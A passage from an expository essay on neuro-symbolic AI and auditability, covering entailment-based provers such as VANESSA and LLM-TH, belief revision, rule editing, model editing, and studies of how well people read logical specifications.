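2. An entailment model compares pairs of pieces. If A entails B, VANESSA adds the rule `A → B`. If A contradicts B, it adds `A → ¬B`.
3. A solver reasons from the original formulas and the added rules, using exact matching only.

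From "Alex plays football", the model can infer "Alex does sports" without also allowing the reverse. Opposites now lead to a negation instead of a match. Chains of inference are also safer, because if A really entails B and B really entails C, then A entails C. With similarity, the first and last statements in a chain can be unrelated even when every link is a fair judgement.

Sadeddine and Suchanek later adapted VANESSA to answer questions directly, in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*. In their example, the question is whether Lisa is fond of chocolate. Lisa is "the biggest tomato lover I know" and a fan of bread. Anyone who likes bread likes chocolate or cheese, and anyone who likes eating tomatoes can't stand the thought of cheese.

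VANESSA's proof has 14 lines, and four of them are entailments:

- Lisa is a fan of bread, so Lisa likes bread.
- Lisa is the biggest tomato lover I know, so Lisa likes eating tomatoes.
- Lisa can't stand the thought of cheese, so Lisa does not like cheese.
- Lisa likes chocolate, so Lisa is fond of chocolate.

The interface draws logical steps as green arrows and entailments as grey ones. Users have to check only the entailments, each of which is a short question in plain English. That is much easier to judge than a similarity score of 0.92 between `someone` and `MERGE(p)`.

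### Errors in the entailment steps

The grey steps need checking. Sadeddine and Suchanek examined invalid reasoning that VANESSA had passed and found that faulty entailments were the main cause, accounting for up to 100% of the cases. In one case, the premises were that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete, and the conclusion was that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The entailment model had accepted that "Djokovic is an athlete" entails the conclusion by itself.

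This is the same error as the dog-and-animal one, though this model is supposed to respect direction. Sadeddine and Suchanek suggest that the model had learned in training that Djokovic plays tennis professionally. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general fault of language models, which tend to accept an inference because they remember the statements in it. Further training on counterfactual examples consistently improved the models' performance on both ordinary tests and tests designed to expose the bias. People who check the grey steps may make the same mistake, because they also know that Djokovic plays professionally.

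Bad entailments can also make the premises contradict each other, as `big` and `small` did. VANESSA's solver limits the damage by using a restricted logic in which a contradiction doesn't prove every statement. On one set of ProofWriter reasoning steps, some with a "not" inserted, 99% of the steps VANESSA accepted were valid, compared with 70% when a conventional solver replaced its own.

Recording the matches helps people find false ones but not missing ones. If the entailment model doesn't match "is a fan of bread" to "likes bread", VANESSA answers "unknown", and there is no proof or grey arrow to check. VANESSA also generates its entailments for each question, so nobody can approve them in advance.

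### What matching gains and costs

VANESSA can also run without a neural network, matching two pieces only if their wording is identical. Comparing the two versions measures what neural matching adds. Sadeddine and Suchanek compared both with LINC and with language models on their own, using two small models, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters and Ministral 3.

For FOLIO, the table also gives precision (the share of the system's "yes" and "no" answers that were right) and recall (the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" or "no" that the system got right). All figures are percentages.

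| System | ProofWriter accuracy | ProntoQA accuracy | FOLIO accuracy | FOLIO precision | FOLIO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully symbolic** | | | | | |
| VANESSA, identical wording | 88.3 | 39.0 | 36.1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| **Mixed** | | | | | |
| VANESSA, LLaMA 3 | 65.9 | 84.2 | 49.5 | 59.1 | 40.7 |
| VANESSA, Ministral 3 | 63.0 | 92.7 | 50.5 | 70.6 | 35.6 |
| LINC, LLaMA 3 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 34.1 | 86.8 | 24.4 |
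| LINC, Ministral 3 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 33.2 | 84.8 | 28.9 |
| **Purely neural** | | | | | |
| LLaMA 3, direct answer | 27.0 | 59.2 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 71.9 |
| Ministral 3, direct answer | 58.2 | 68.9 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning in prose | 45.3 | 68.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Ministral 3, reasoning in prose | 64.7 | 64.0 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 34.1 |

The trade-off is clearest on FOLIO. The percentages imply that the symbolic version gave definite answers to only four of the 135 questions that had them, and all four were right. With LLaMA 3 doing the matching, VANESSA gave 93 definite answers, 55 right and 38 wrong. Somebody who needs to rely on every answer would prefer the symbolic version, despite how few definite answers it gives.

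On ProofWriter, neural matching lowered accuracy by more than 22 points. The puzzles use the same few phrases throughout, so matching identical wording was nearly always enough, and the entailment model added little except mistakes. This suggests that developers should turn on neural matching only where the wording varies.

When phrasing does vary, the gain can be large, with little loss of precision. One dataset in Sadeddine and Suchanek's earlier tests on checking reasoning steps used varied phrasing and had some "not"s inserted. On that dataset, LLaMA 3 raised the share of valid steps that VANESSA recognised from 4% to 69%, while precision fell from 78% to 76%.

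The two VANESSA rows with a neural model also show what an auditor faces when a company changes models. Both use the same parser, patterns and solver, and differ only in the entailment model. Changing that model raised accuracy on ProntoQA from 84.2% to 92.7%, but lowered it from 56.8% to 50% on one part of another benchmark, LogicBench.

LINC did better than VANESSA with a neural model on ProofWriter and on another part of LogicBench, so Sadeddine and Suchanek's figures don't support their claim that VANESSA is consistently more accurate. Larger models would probably make fewer entailment errors, but they would also answer better on their own and write better formulas for LINC, so we can't tell from these results which design would be most accurate with current models. Sadeddine and Suchanek caution that none of the methods they tested for checking reasoning is reliable enough for high-stakes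 use.

### Graphs of embeddings

VANESSA keeps the neural part as small as possible. A proposal for "quasilinguistic neural representations" instead makes embeddings the normal way to store knowledge. The representations would be graphs much like the ones Chanin and Hunter start from, but with an embedding at each node instead of a word. AI systems would learn them from data and reason with them partly by similarity matching.

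This is a deliberate middle position between readable formulas and an ordinary neural network. An embedding can capture things that words can't, such as the exact look of a face, while the graph keeps the parts of a statement separate. The graphs would sit in a store outside the network, so people could find and change a particular item, and every system that used the store would get the correction. Some graphs would translate fairly well into English, but others might not. In the worst plausible case, a person could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but not which claim about stars it contained.

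One objection is that learning will put whatever people can't understand into the parts nobody has constrained. The false synonyms that de Jong and Sha found in place of rules are a small example. A store made of embeddings would have far more room for this.

The proposal's supporters could answer that even rough graphs are much better than none, because they would let people find out which topics a system has information about and where to look when an answer is wrong. But an auditor couldn't tell from the graphs whether the system would ever reach a forbidden conclusion, and would have to test its behavior.

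## What happens when someone edits a rule

Chanin and Hunter wanted readable rules so that people could remove the bad ones. The argument's fourth premise is that such an edit changes the system's behaviour as intended and in no other way. This places three demands on an edit:

- It takes effect, so the answer that prompted the edit changes.
- Its consequences follow, so conclusions that depended on the old item change too.
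- Nothing else changes.

A company that stops paying a bonus but still deducts the tax on it has met the first demand and failed the second.

### Adding and deleting in exact logic

Suppose that the company with the night-shift bonus has moved all its guards to the night shift. Its rule base now contains:

1. `Employee(X) ∧ Nights(X) → Bonus(X)`
2. `Bonus(X) → TaxForm(X)`
3. `Guard(X) → Nights(X)`

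The stored facts are `Employee(Ana)`, `Guard(Ana)` and, from a time sheet, `Nights(Ana)`.

Additions work very well here. If somebody adds the rule that everyone with a bonus gets an invitation to a dinner, the solver can prove at once that Ana is invited, along with anything that follows from being invited. Nobody has to update those conclusions one by one. If Cn(Γ) stands for everything provable from a rule base Γ, then:

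`if Γ ⊆ Δ, then Cn(Γ) ⊆ Cn(Δ)`

A larger rule base proves everything that the smaller one did. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It means that an addition never removes a conclusion and a deletion never creates one, so people who test an addition only have to look for unwanted new conclusions. (There may be a great many of these if the new item contradicts an old one.)

Deletions are less predictable. Suppose the time sheet was wrong and somebody deletes `Nights(Ana)`. The solver still proves `Bonus(Ana)`, because Ana is a guard and rule 3 puts guards on nights. That may be what the company wants, but it will surprise an editor who expected the bonus to disappear.

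### Keeping track of reasons

Some systems store the conclusions they derive to save time later, and a stored conclusion can remain after an edit removes every reason for it. Deriving everything again after each edit would solve this, but is slow for a large rule base.

Truth maintenance systems, also called reason maintenance systems, offer a faster way. Doyle, who published an early one called RMS in 1979, explains that they record inferences, called justifications, and use these records to trace the consequences of a change. In Ana's case, `Nights(Ana)` has two justifications: the time sheet, and `Guard(Ana)` together with rule 3. The bonus has one justification, which includes `Nights(Ana)`, and the tax form has one, which includes the bonus.

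A conclusion stays as long as at least one of its justifications is intact. When somebody deletes the time sheet entry, the system checks `Nights(Ana)`, finds the second justification and stops. If Ana later changes jobs and somebody deletes `Guard(Ana)`, the system withdraws `Nights(Ana)`, then the bonus, then the tax form, without changing anyone else's records.

Circular justifications require an extra check. Suppose payroll also has the rule `TaxForm(X) → Bonus(X)`. The bonus and the tax form now justify each other, so a system that only checked for an intact justification would never remove either one. The system also has to check that each chain of reasons ends in something a person entered.

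These records are also useful before an edit, because an editor can see which other reasons support a conclusion. But they cover only the inferences the system has already made, and there may be other ways to derive the same conclusion.

### Choosing what to give up

Now suppose that all the original facts are still in place, and payroll learns that Ana should not get a bonus. At least one premise has to go, but logic doesn't determine which. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, founded the modern theory of belief revision by setting out conditions that a rational choice should meet. The unwanted conclusion must really disappear, for example, and nothing should go without need. Four edits to the company's rule base achieve this without a superfluous deletion:

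- delete rule 1
- delete `Employee(Ana)`
- delete the time sheet entry and rule 3
- delete the time sheet entry and `Guard(Ana)`

A program designed to make the fewest deletions would choose one of the first two, either abolishing the bonus for the whole company or recording that Ana doesn't work there.

Belief revision theory therefore adds a ranking of how reluctant people are to give up each item, which it calls entrenchment. If the company ranks its rules and staff list above time sheets and job titles, the program will choose the last option. But somebody has to supply the ranking, and the right edit may not be a deletion. If Ana is on probation, for example, and the company never meant the bonus for people on probation, the best edit is to add a condition to rule 1.

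### Exceptions with distant effects

With the exception, rule 1 becomes:

`Employee(X) ∧ Nights(X) ∧ not Probation(X) → Bonus(X)`

Here `not` works as it did in the fraudster rule, so the bonus now applies by default unless the solver finds a reason against it. Monotonicity no longer holds, so additions can remove conclusions and deletions can create them.

An edit can change who gets the bonus even if the editor never touches the bonus rule or has any reason to read it. Somebody in the training department might add the rule `NewContract(X) → Probation(X)` so that new staff receive an induction course. If promotions also come with new contracts, people who have worked nights for ten years will lose their bonus when they are promoted. Later, somebody might delete old probation records to protect privacy, and the solver would start awarding bonuses to anyone whose probation was still running.

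In a language like Prolog, a program can at least work out which predicates an edit could affect. It draws an arrow from each predicate in a rule's conditions to the predicate in its conclusion, then follows the arrows from `Probation`. They lead to `Bonus`, `TaxForm` and the dinner invitations. With exact matching, the edit cannot affect any other predicate. This is a strong guarantee for the third demand, although in a large rule base the list of predicates may be too long to be very useful.

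XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computer orders, is the best-known record of the work such maintenance takes. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the system had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, so people evidently could make thousands of useful edits. But it was becoming harder to change, and the company was rewriting it in a new language, RIME. XCON's rules updated a shared working memory as they ran, so one rule could prevent another from running, which made the effects of an edit hard to see from the rule itself.

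### A deleted rule under similarity matching

Similarity matching makes even a simple deletion unreliable. Suppose somebody decides that the system should no longer condemn hanging up, and deletes the hang-up rule. The rule base also contains "It's rude to cut someone off":

`cut-off(C) ∧ ARG2(C,S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(C)`

The situation is still "hanging up on someone", with the facts `hang-up(h1)`, `ARG2(h1,s1)` and `someone(s1)`. If `cut-off` and `hang-up` have a similarity score of 0.93 and the threshold is 0.9, the prover matches them. The other conditions match exactly, so the proof of `BAD(h1)` scores 0.93. The verdict is the same as before the deletion.

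The editor could not have seen the second proof in the earlier trace, because Chanin and Hunter's prover looks for the proof with the highest score, and the hang-up rule gave a perfect 1. If the editor now deletes the rule about cutting people off, a rule about interrupting may take its place, since a collection of 290,000 rules of thumb is likely to contain many near-duplicates. Each deletion also removes a rule that somebody may want in other cases.

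The editor could also raise the threshold to 0.94, which would block the match. But the threshold applies to every rule. In the earlier invented scores, `someone` matched `person` at 0.92, so rules about "someone" would no longer apply to a person.

Another option is to add a blocking rule:

`hang-up(X) → ¬BAD(X)`

This goes further than the deletion did, because it declares that hanging up isn't bad. The old proof also still works, so the prover can now derive both `BAD(h1)` and `¬BAD(h1)`. Similarity works in both directions, so the blocking rule also applies to real cases of cutting someone off, again at 0.93. A system that keeps only the highest-scoring verdict would still get both acts right when the description uses a rule's exact word. For a wording that matches neither rule exactly, such as "ending the call", the verdict would depend on which rule's word was more similar.

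In a prover that allows exceptions, the editor could instead add `not hang-up(C)` to the conditions of the cut-off rule. This disables the rule completely, though it looks more precise. When someone cuts a person off, the prover tests the exception by trying to prove `hang-up(c1)`. It matches this to `cut-off(c1)` with a score of 0.93 and treats the exception as applying.

The most precise option is a list of forbidden matches. If the pair `hang-up` and `cut-off` is on it, their score is 0 and all other scores stay the same. But whoever writes the list has to anticipate every wording. "Hanging up on my cousin" produces the predicate `hanging`, which could still match `cut-off`. Merged nodes are harder to exclude because they all share the label `MERGE`. Even when a match is forbidden, the prover may still get from `hang-up` to `cut-off` through a rule about a third predicate.

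### Correcting a language model's inferences

*LLM-Based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases* (Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-TH, a prover whose predicates are English phrases. A language model estimates the probability that one phrase entails another, and LLM-TH multiplies these estimates to score a proof. Unlike cosine similarity, the estimate can change when the two phrases are swapped. Users can overrule the model by listing intended inferences, which score 1, and forbidden inferences, which score 0.

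In one example, a user wants a Mediterranean fish recipe that "packs some heat". The choices include a fiery trout souvlaki and a mustard-flavoured Sicilian cuttlefish. The model gives a low score to the inference that souvlaki is Mediterranean and a high score to the inference that cuttlefish are fish, though they are molluscs. One entry on each list corrects these errors, and LLM-TH recommends the trout.

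The approach goes back to *Verifiable, Debuggable, and Repairable Commonsense Logical Reasoning* (2024), whose prover worked only with small rule bases and with predicates that take one argument. The 2025 paper proves a guarantee for each list. A proof that uses an intended inference ranks above the same proof with the model's own estimate, and any proof that uses a forbidden inference scores 0. These guarantees apply to particular proofs, so the system could still conclude that a cuttlefish is a fish if the rule base also contained a rule that everything a fishmonger sells is fish. A repaired proof could also rank below a different proof of a wrong answer.

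The experiments measured accuracy and speed and didn't test how a repair affects the answers to other questions, but one of them is directly relevant to deleting a rule. Toroghi and colleagues wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions for a rule base of more than 32,000 rules about subjects such as food, vehicles and diseases. With every rule in place, LLM-TH answered all the questions correctly. When they removed one rule from the proof of each question, it still answered 97% correctly. The best of the language models that received retrieved rules and reasoned in prose answered 77% correctly.

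LLM-TH did so well because its entailment model made up for missing rules. When no rule connected earning money in a country with submitting tax forms there, the model made the connection itself. This helps when a rule is missing by accident, but if someone deleted the rule because it was wrong, the deletion may have no effect. When the researchers removed several rules per question, accuracy fell sharply with the original small entailment models but held up with a larger model that reasoned step by step. So a better model may make deletion less effective. The editor can add the inference to the forbidden list, but has to know which inference the model will use instead of the deleted rule.

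### Asking people for missing rules

Adding a rule should be easier than removing one, if people can supply the right rule. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they can, using a system called CORGI. CORGI takes requests that include a reason. For example, a user might ask for a reminder to bring an umbrella if it is going to rain, because they want to stay dry. CORGI tries to prove that the action will achieve the goal. When it can't complete the proof, it asks the user how it would know that the goal holds. In one successful dialogue, the user answered that having an umbrella would keep them dry, and then that a reminder would ensure they had the umbrella. These two rules completed the proof.

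Twenty-eight people worked through ten such requests. CORGI's own 228 facts and rules weren't enough to complete any of the proofs. With people's answers, CORGI completed 15.6% of the tasks for newcomers and 35% for four people who knew the system well. It used similarity matching to connect people's words with its rules. When the researchers replaced this with perfect matching, the rates rose only to 21.6% and 45.7%.

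Much of the remaining failure came from the parser, which could handle only one small step at a time. One user explained that a reminder about a water shut-off would make it possible to fill bottles. The answer was correct, but it combined two steps, so CORGI couldn't use it. Current language models would handle such answers much better, but they wouldn't solve the problem of people giving the wrong kind of rule. When CORGI asked how it would know that a home stays dry in a thunderstorm, one user replied "if the floor is not wet". That is a way to check that the home is dry, but it doesn't help keep it dry. CORGI needed the user to say that the windows are closed.

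Participants contributed 96 rules, 31 of them distinct. The study checked whether each rule completed the request that had prompted it, but not whether the rule held in other situations. For example, the rule that people with umbrellas stay dry works in the rain, but it would give the wrong answer about someone holding an umbrella in a swimming pool. CORGI limits the damage from such rules by keeping each user's rules separate, which also prevents users from benefiting from each other's corrections.

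A more recent system, ARGOS, asks a language model for the missing rules. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, illustrate it with a children's text about an arctic fox whose coat turns white in winter. The question is whether the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The text doesn't settle this, so ARGOS proceeds as follows:

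1. A solver lists the statements that already follow from the text, such as that the fox turns white.
2. A language model proposes something that follows from one or two of them, such as that the fox reflects sunlight.
3. The model rates whether the new rule is common sense and whether it is relevant. ARGOS keeps the rule if both ratings are above 0.3.
4. The solver tries again with the new rule.

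Cotnareanu and colleagues report considerable improvements over earlier methods on problems with missing background knowledge. They criticise the 2024 version of Toroghi's prover for considering too few possible rules. But ARGOS's threshold of 0.3 admits rules that the model rates as doubtful. ARGOS also asks the language model the question directly, several times in each round, and accepts the majority answer if enough replies agree, so some of its answers don't come from the rules.

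The rule about sunlight mentions only this fox, so it can't cause trouble elsewhere, but it also won't help with an arctic hare. CORGI's umbrella rule can help in other cases, but it can also cause trouble there. The more cases a rule covers, the more useful it is as a correction, and the more cases somebody has to check. SymDiag avoids this choice by repairing the reasoning for one problem at a time. Cui and colleagues report that its counterexamples and missing premises make repeated rounds of correction much more successful. However, these repairs leave no general rule for the next problem.

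### Corrections kept in a memory

TeachMe stores users' corrections as English sentences and leaves its language model unchanged. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) gives an example in which TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny. The user points out that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe then gives a new reason, that magnets attract copper, which the user also corrects. TeachMe saves both corrections in its memory and then correctly answers the user's question about a copper pan.

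Eight people from the researchers' organisation each corrected TeachMe's answers to five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. TeachMe's score on 26 related questions that they hadn't seen rose from 38% to 55%. In total, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. This is good evidence that ordinary corrections can carry over to new questions, which is the second demand.

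TeachMe did worse on the third demand. One of the seven spoiled answers was to a question about which animals use gills to breathe. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, but it switched to penguins after retrieving a user's true but irrelevant statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

In a larger test, a program simulated the user by supplying a relevant fact for each training question that TeachMe got wrong. This raised accuracy on 500 new questions from 72.6% to 77%, a net gain of 22 answers. But 74 answers changed from wrong to right, which implies that about 52 changed from right to wrong. Some of the gains were also luck, since 12 of the 50 that the researchers examined rested on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent argument.

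TeachMe selects up to five sentences from its memory, mainly by the words they share with the question, and gives them to the language model. The model doesn't have to use them. In 27 of 50 sampled questions that TeachMe still got wrong, the fact it needed was in its memory, but the search hadn't found it. Anyone who inspected the memory would have seen the correction there and might have assumed it was working. Newer models are probably harder to distract with a remark about magnetism, but they can't use a correction that the search doesn't return.

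### Editing a network's weights

Other researchers change the network itself through model editing. They look for the weights that matter most for a fact and adjust them so that the network gives a new answer. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues avoided this in 2022 because such edits could cause uncontrollable changes elsewhere.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier published results looked almost perfect largely because of how researchers had tested the edits. The tests supplied the correct words up to each point in the answer, so the edited network only had to get the next word right. When the networks had to answer on their own, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods failed drastically. These figures concern only the first demand, that the edit takes effect.

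In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the second demand by implanting false facts in language models and asking questions whose answers depended indirectly on those facts, such as estimates several steps removed. Editing selected weights worked poorly, as did putting the fact in the prompt. Training on many generated documents that took the fact for granted often worked, and the new fact then affected related answers much as a real one would. Facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile.

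The consequences of an edit can follow in a neural network too, but people have to test the network to find out which ones did. With exact rules, a solver can derive all the consequences from the edited rule base, or show that a particular conclusion no longer follows.

### Training a network to satisfy a formula

Some methods combine a readable rule with a change to the weights. Wagner and d’Avlia Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, use Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical formulas into targets for training. One of their formulas is about fairness, where G is the network's decision about a person:

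`∀x,y (Risk(x) = Risk(y) → (G(x) ↔ G(y)))`

A formula can express the rule that people in the same risk category should get the same decision. The system uses the network's outputs to score how nearly the formula holds, from 0 to 1. A user can query a trained network with the formula and, if the score is low, retrain the network to raise it. The user then queries the network again and repeats the process if necessary.

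This gives people a way to act on what they find, which Wagner and d'Avila Garcez say most explanation methods lack. But a high score doesn't prove that the formula always holds. If the score is an average over pairs of people, a formula that fails completely for one pair in 100 can still score 0.99. The formula also takes the risk categories as given, so if they are biased against some group, a network can satisfy the formula perfectly and still treat that group unfairly.

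Wagner and d'Avila Garcez note that retraining often makes networks forget things they had learned. Repeating the queries can reveal this, but only for formulas that somebody thought to check. People can read and edit the formula, but the network doesn't use it to make decisions. If the company deletes the formula, the network will make the same decisions until somebody retrains it.

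## Whether people can read and check logical forms

The argument's fifth premise is that people can read logical forms well enough to notice bad rules, which they must do before they can fix them. Its advocates seldom test this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people can interpret formulas in temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. Three of the papers cited research on how people understand such things. No paper had anyone but its own authors interpret a formula.

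### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ran the missing test with 62 adults. The formulas described how a robot would play capture the flag on a grid. A made-up example in the same style is:

`G[0,20] ¬touching-red ∧ F[0,20] at-flag ∧ F[21,30] at-home`

`G[0,20]` means "at every step from 0 to 20", and `F[0,20]` means "at some step from 0 to 20". So the robot must stay clear of the red players for the first 20 steps, reach the flag during that time, and be home at some point in the next ten steps.

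Participants saw a map and a specification like this one. The robot could follow any plan that met the specification, and participants had to decide whether it would always win. To win, the robot had to bring the flag home without running into any of the red players, which never moved. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plans that met it would lose. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases. Some cases showed the raw formula, some an indented English version, and some a decision tree.

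On average, people got 45% right. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People did not do significantly better with the English version or the decision tree than with the raw formula, although they preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Longer specifications weren't significantly harder, but Siu told MIT News (2023) that even these were equivalent to a paragraph of text at most, much shorter than those in any real system.

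People tended to approve the specifications they saw, so they usually judged the valid ones correctly but missed the ones that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This mistake is easy to make with the made-up specification, because a reader can easily picture the robot fetching the flag and walking safely home. But the formula doesn't require the robot to avoid the red players after step 20, so it can run into one at step 25 and lose while meeting every condition.

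Thirteen participants said they were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications. They tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. A company would probably have people like them do the checking.

### Making people show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people check specifications by making them work through examples. The robot now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group answered without having to draw any routes. A second group had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any route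 that didn't meet the specification.

Accuracy was 62% in the first group, 66% in the second and 67% in the third, and the differences weren't significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. These figures exclude eight of the 55 participants, who had given up on the task.

This time, a specification's validity didn't predict whether people judged it correctly, so the bias towards approval may depend on the details of the task. But the routes from the second group show a similar error. When people wrongly approved an invalid specification, their routes were more likely to meet it than when they correctly rejected one. They had understood the formula well enough to follow it but had missed the losing routes it allowed. One participant used a better method, which was to look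 for ways to lose: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged."

### Checking a proof and approving a rule

The participants in both experiments had to consider every route a specification allowed, combine the specification with a map, and keep track of time. Neither experiment asked them to check a proof. A proof checker can confirm the steps of a proof, so a person only has to judge one case, such as whether the answering machine that picked up Dana's call counts as someone.

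Approving a rule in advance is much more like the task in the experiments. Anyone can read "It's rude to hang up on someone" and agree, just as anyone can picture a winning route. To find the fault in the rule, a reviewer has to think of an exception, such as a call from a fraudster, before it comes up.

Some older studies used shorter formulas. Siu and colleagues describe one in which students on a formal methods course interpreted Z, a specification language. The students were right 89% of the time about the symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. In another study, computer scientists trained in Z reverted to everyday reasoning when a formula referred to familiar things. Readable predicate names may therefore encourage people to judge the topic instead of the formula.

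*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) uses a task closer to ordinary work. Its 86 participants read a function from a program and a postcondition, a logical statement of what should be true after the function runs, and decided whether the postcondition captured what the function does. They judged poorly and were overconfident in their judgments.

Other recent studies rely on opinions. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained programmers rated how well specifications helped them understand a program, and gave the machine-written ones about the same marks as the reference versions. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, since the people in the first flag experiment also liked the English format that did not improve their accuracy. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes building software around readable specifications.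 It acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how much easier people find them to read, though an experiment is planned.

### Rules that taught people something

The best evidence for the fifth premise comes from inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave 22 students who knew Prolog a problem about invented chemicals. It had the same structure as working out who is whose grandparent, disguised by the new vocabulary. Only one student found the rule from examples. The other 21 then answered seven questions about new cases and got 1.76 right on average. After they saw the rules that a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test.

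This meets Donald Michie's 1988 standard, which requires a learning program to teach people what it has learned and improve their performance. But the students had to apply the rules to given cases, which a solver does better than any person. They didn't have to judge whether the rules were right, a task an auditor can't delegate.

In another experiment, 78 students read four definitions of family relationships. They understood the definitions better when the conditions used the words `father` and `mother` rather than codes such as `q1` and `q2`. Students who could say what a definition meant also answered more questions about it correctly. So the names that McDermott's test removes do help people, but only if the names are accurate, as the inverted switches showed.

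Short rules were not always easy. The hardest definition was that of an ancestor, which needs only two rules once `parent` has been defined:

- `parent(X,Y) → ancestor(X,Y)`
- `parent(X,Z) ∧ ancestor(Z,Y) → ancestor(X,Y)`

Only 32 of the 78 students recognised the definition of `ancestor`. Its second rule uses `ancestor` to define `ancestor`, so a reader has to apply the rule repeatedly to see what it covers. One version of the definition of a great-grandparent was much longer, with eight rules, yet 54 students recognised it.

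Rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. A program learned rules for winning, and some participants received these as short English explanations with pictures. The rule for winning in two moves is simply to make a move that gives you two threats and leaves your opponent with none. People who saw it did better than those who learned from examples alone. The rule for winning in three moves requires looking further ahead and has several more conditions, and people who saw it did worse than before.

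Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule has to be small enough for people to learn in full, and using it has to take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. Otherwise people remember a fragment of the rule and apply that. The evidence is thin, because the main comparison involved 58 people whom the researchers selected for middling initial scores, and three earlier trials with undisguised noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. But the explanation fits the difficulty of the ancestor rule.

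Having a language model explain the rules in friendlier English didn't help people in the one trial that measured it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find faults in electrical circuits with as few tests as possible. Of 144 participants, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also read explanations that language models had written from learned logic programs, and 42 read brief ones by experts. The groups' scores didn't differ significantly. Among people who had started well, only the brief explanations helped, though the researchers call that finding exploratory. Language models used as judges had rated the long explanations above the terse templates of earlier studies. A company that shows its reviewers a model's paraphrase of each rule, as AWS does, shouldn't assume that fluent wording improves their judgement.

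### Controlled English

Controlled English, which some early translators required, takes the opposite approach to a free paraphrase. Each permitted sentence corresponds to exactly one formula. One such language is FRETish, which engineers use for requirements on aircraft and medical devices. A FRETish sentence has slots for when a requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, and what that component must do and how soon. With the component left out, a fire alarm's requirement could be:

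`whenever smoke, at next point alarm`

This sentence always becomes `G(smoke → X alarm)`, where `X` means "at the next step". A reviewer who approves the sentence has therefore approved that formula, not a smoother paraphrase that might differ from it.

A reader may not know exactly what the words mean. In FRETish, the trigger `upon` applies when a condition first becomes true, while `whenever` applies at every step at which it is true. If there is smoke at steps 3, 4 and 5, `upon smoke` requires the alarm at step 4 only, and `whenever smoke` requires it at steps 4, 5 and 6. In everyday English the two words are nearly interchangeable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that any controlled natural language is, for practical purposes, a formal language itself. If so, people have to learn it like one, and they may not realize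 this because it resembles English.

A milder way to help readers is to keep the formula and annotate it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain which words of a requirement each part of the formula represents, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

People who can't tell `upon` from `whenever` may still know how a fire alarm should behave. Suppose a program shows them this run:

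| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alarm | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

People can reject the `upon` version without reading either formula, by saying that the alarm should not have stopped while there was still smoke.

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, built a system called ARTEMIS around such questions. It works as follows:

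1. A language model splits a requirement into parts and writes several candidate versions of each part in controlled English.
2. A person confirms that the parts together leave nothing out and add nothing.
3. For one part at a time, a model checker, which is a solver for temporal logic, finds a run that some of the candidates allow and others forbid.
4. The person accepts or rejects the run, and ARTEMIS discards every candidate that disagrees.

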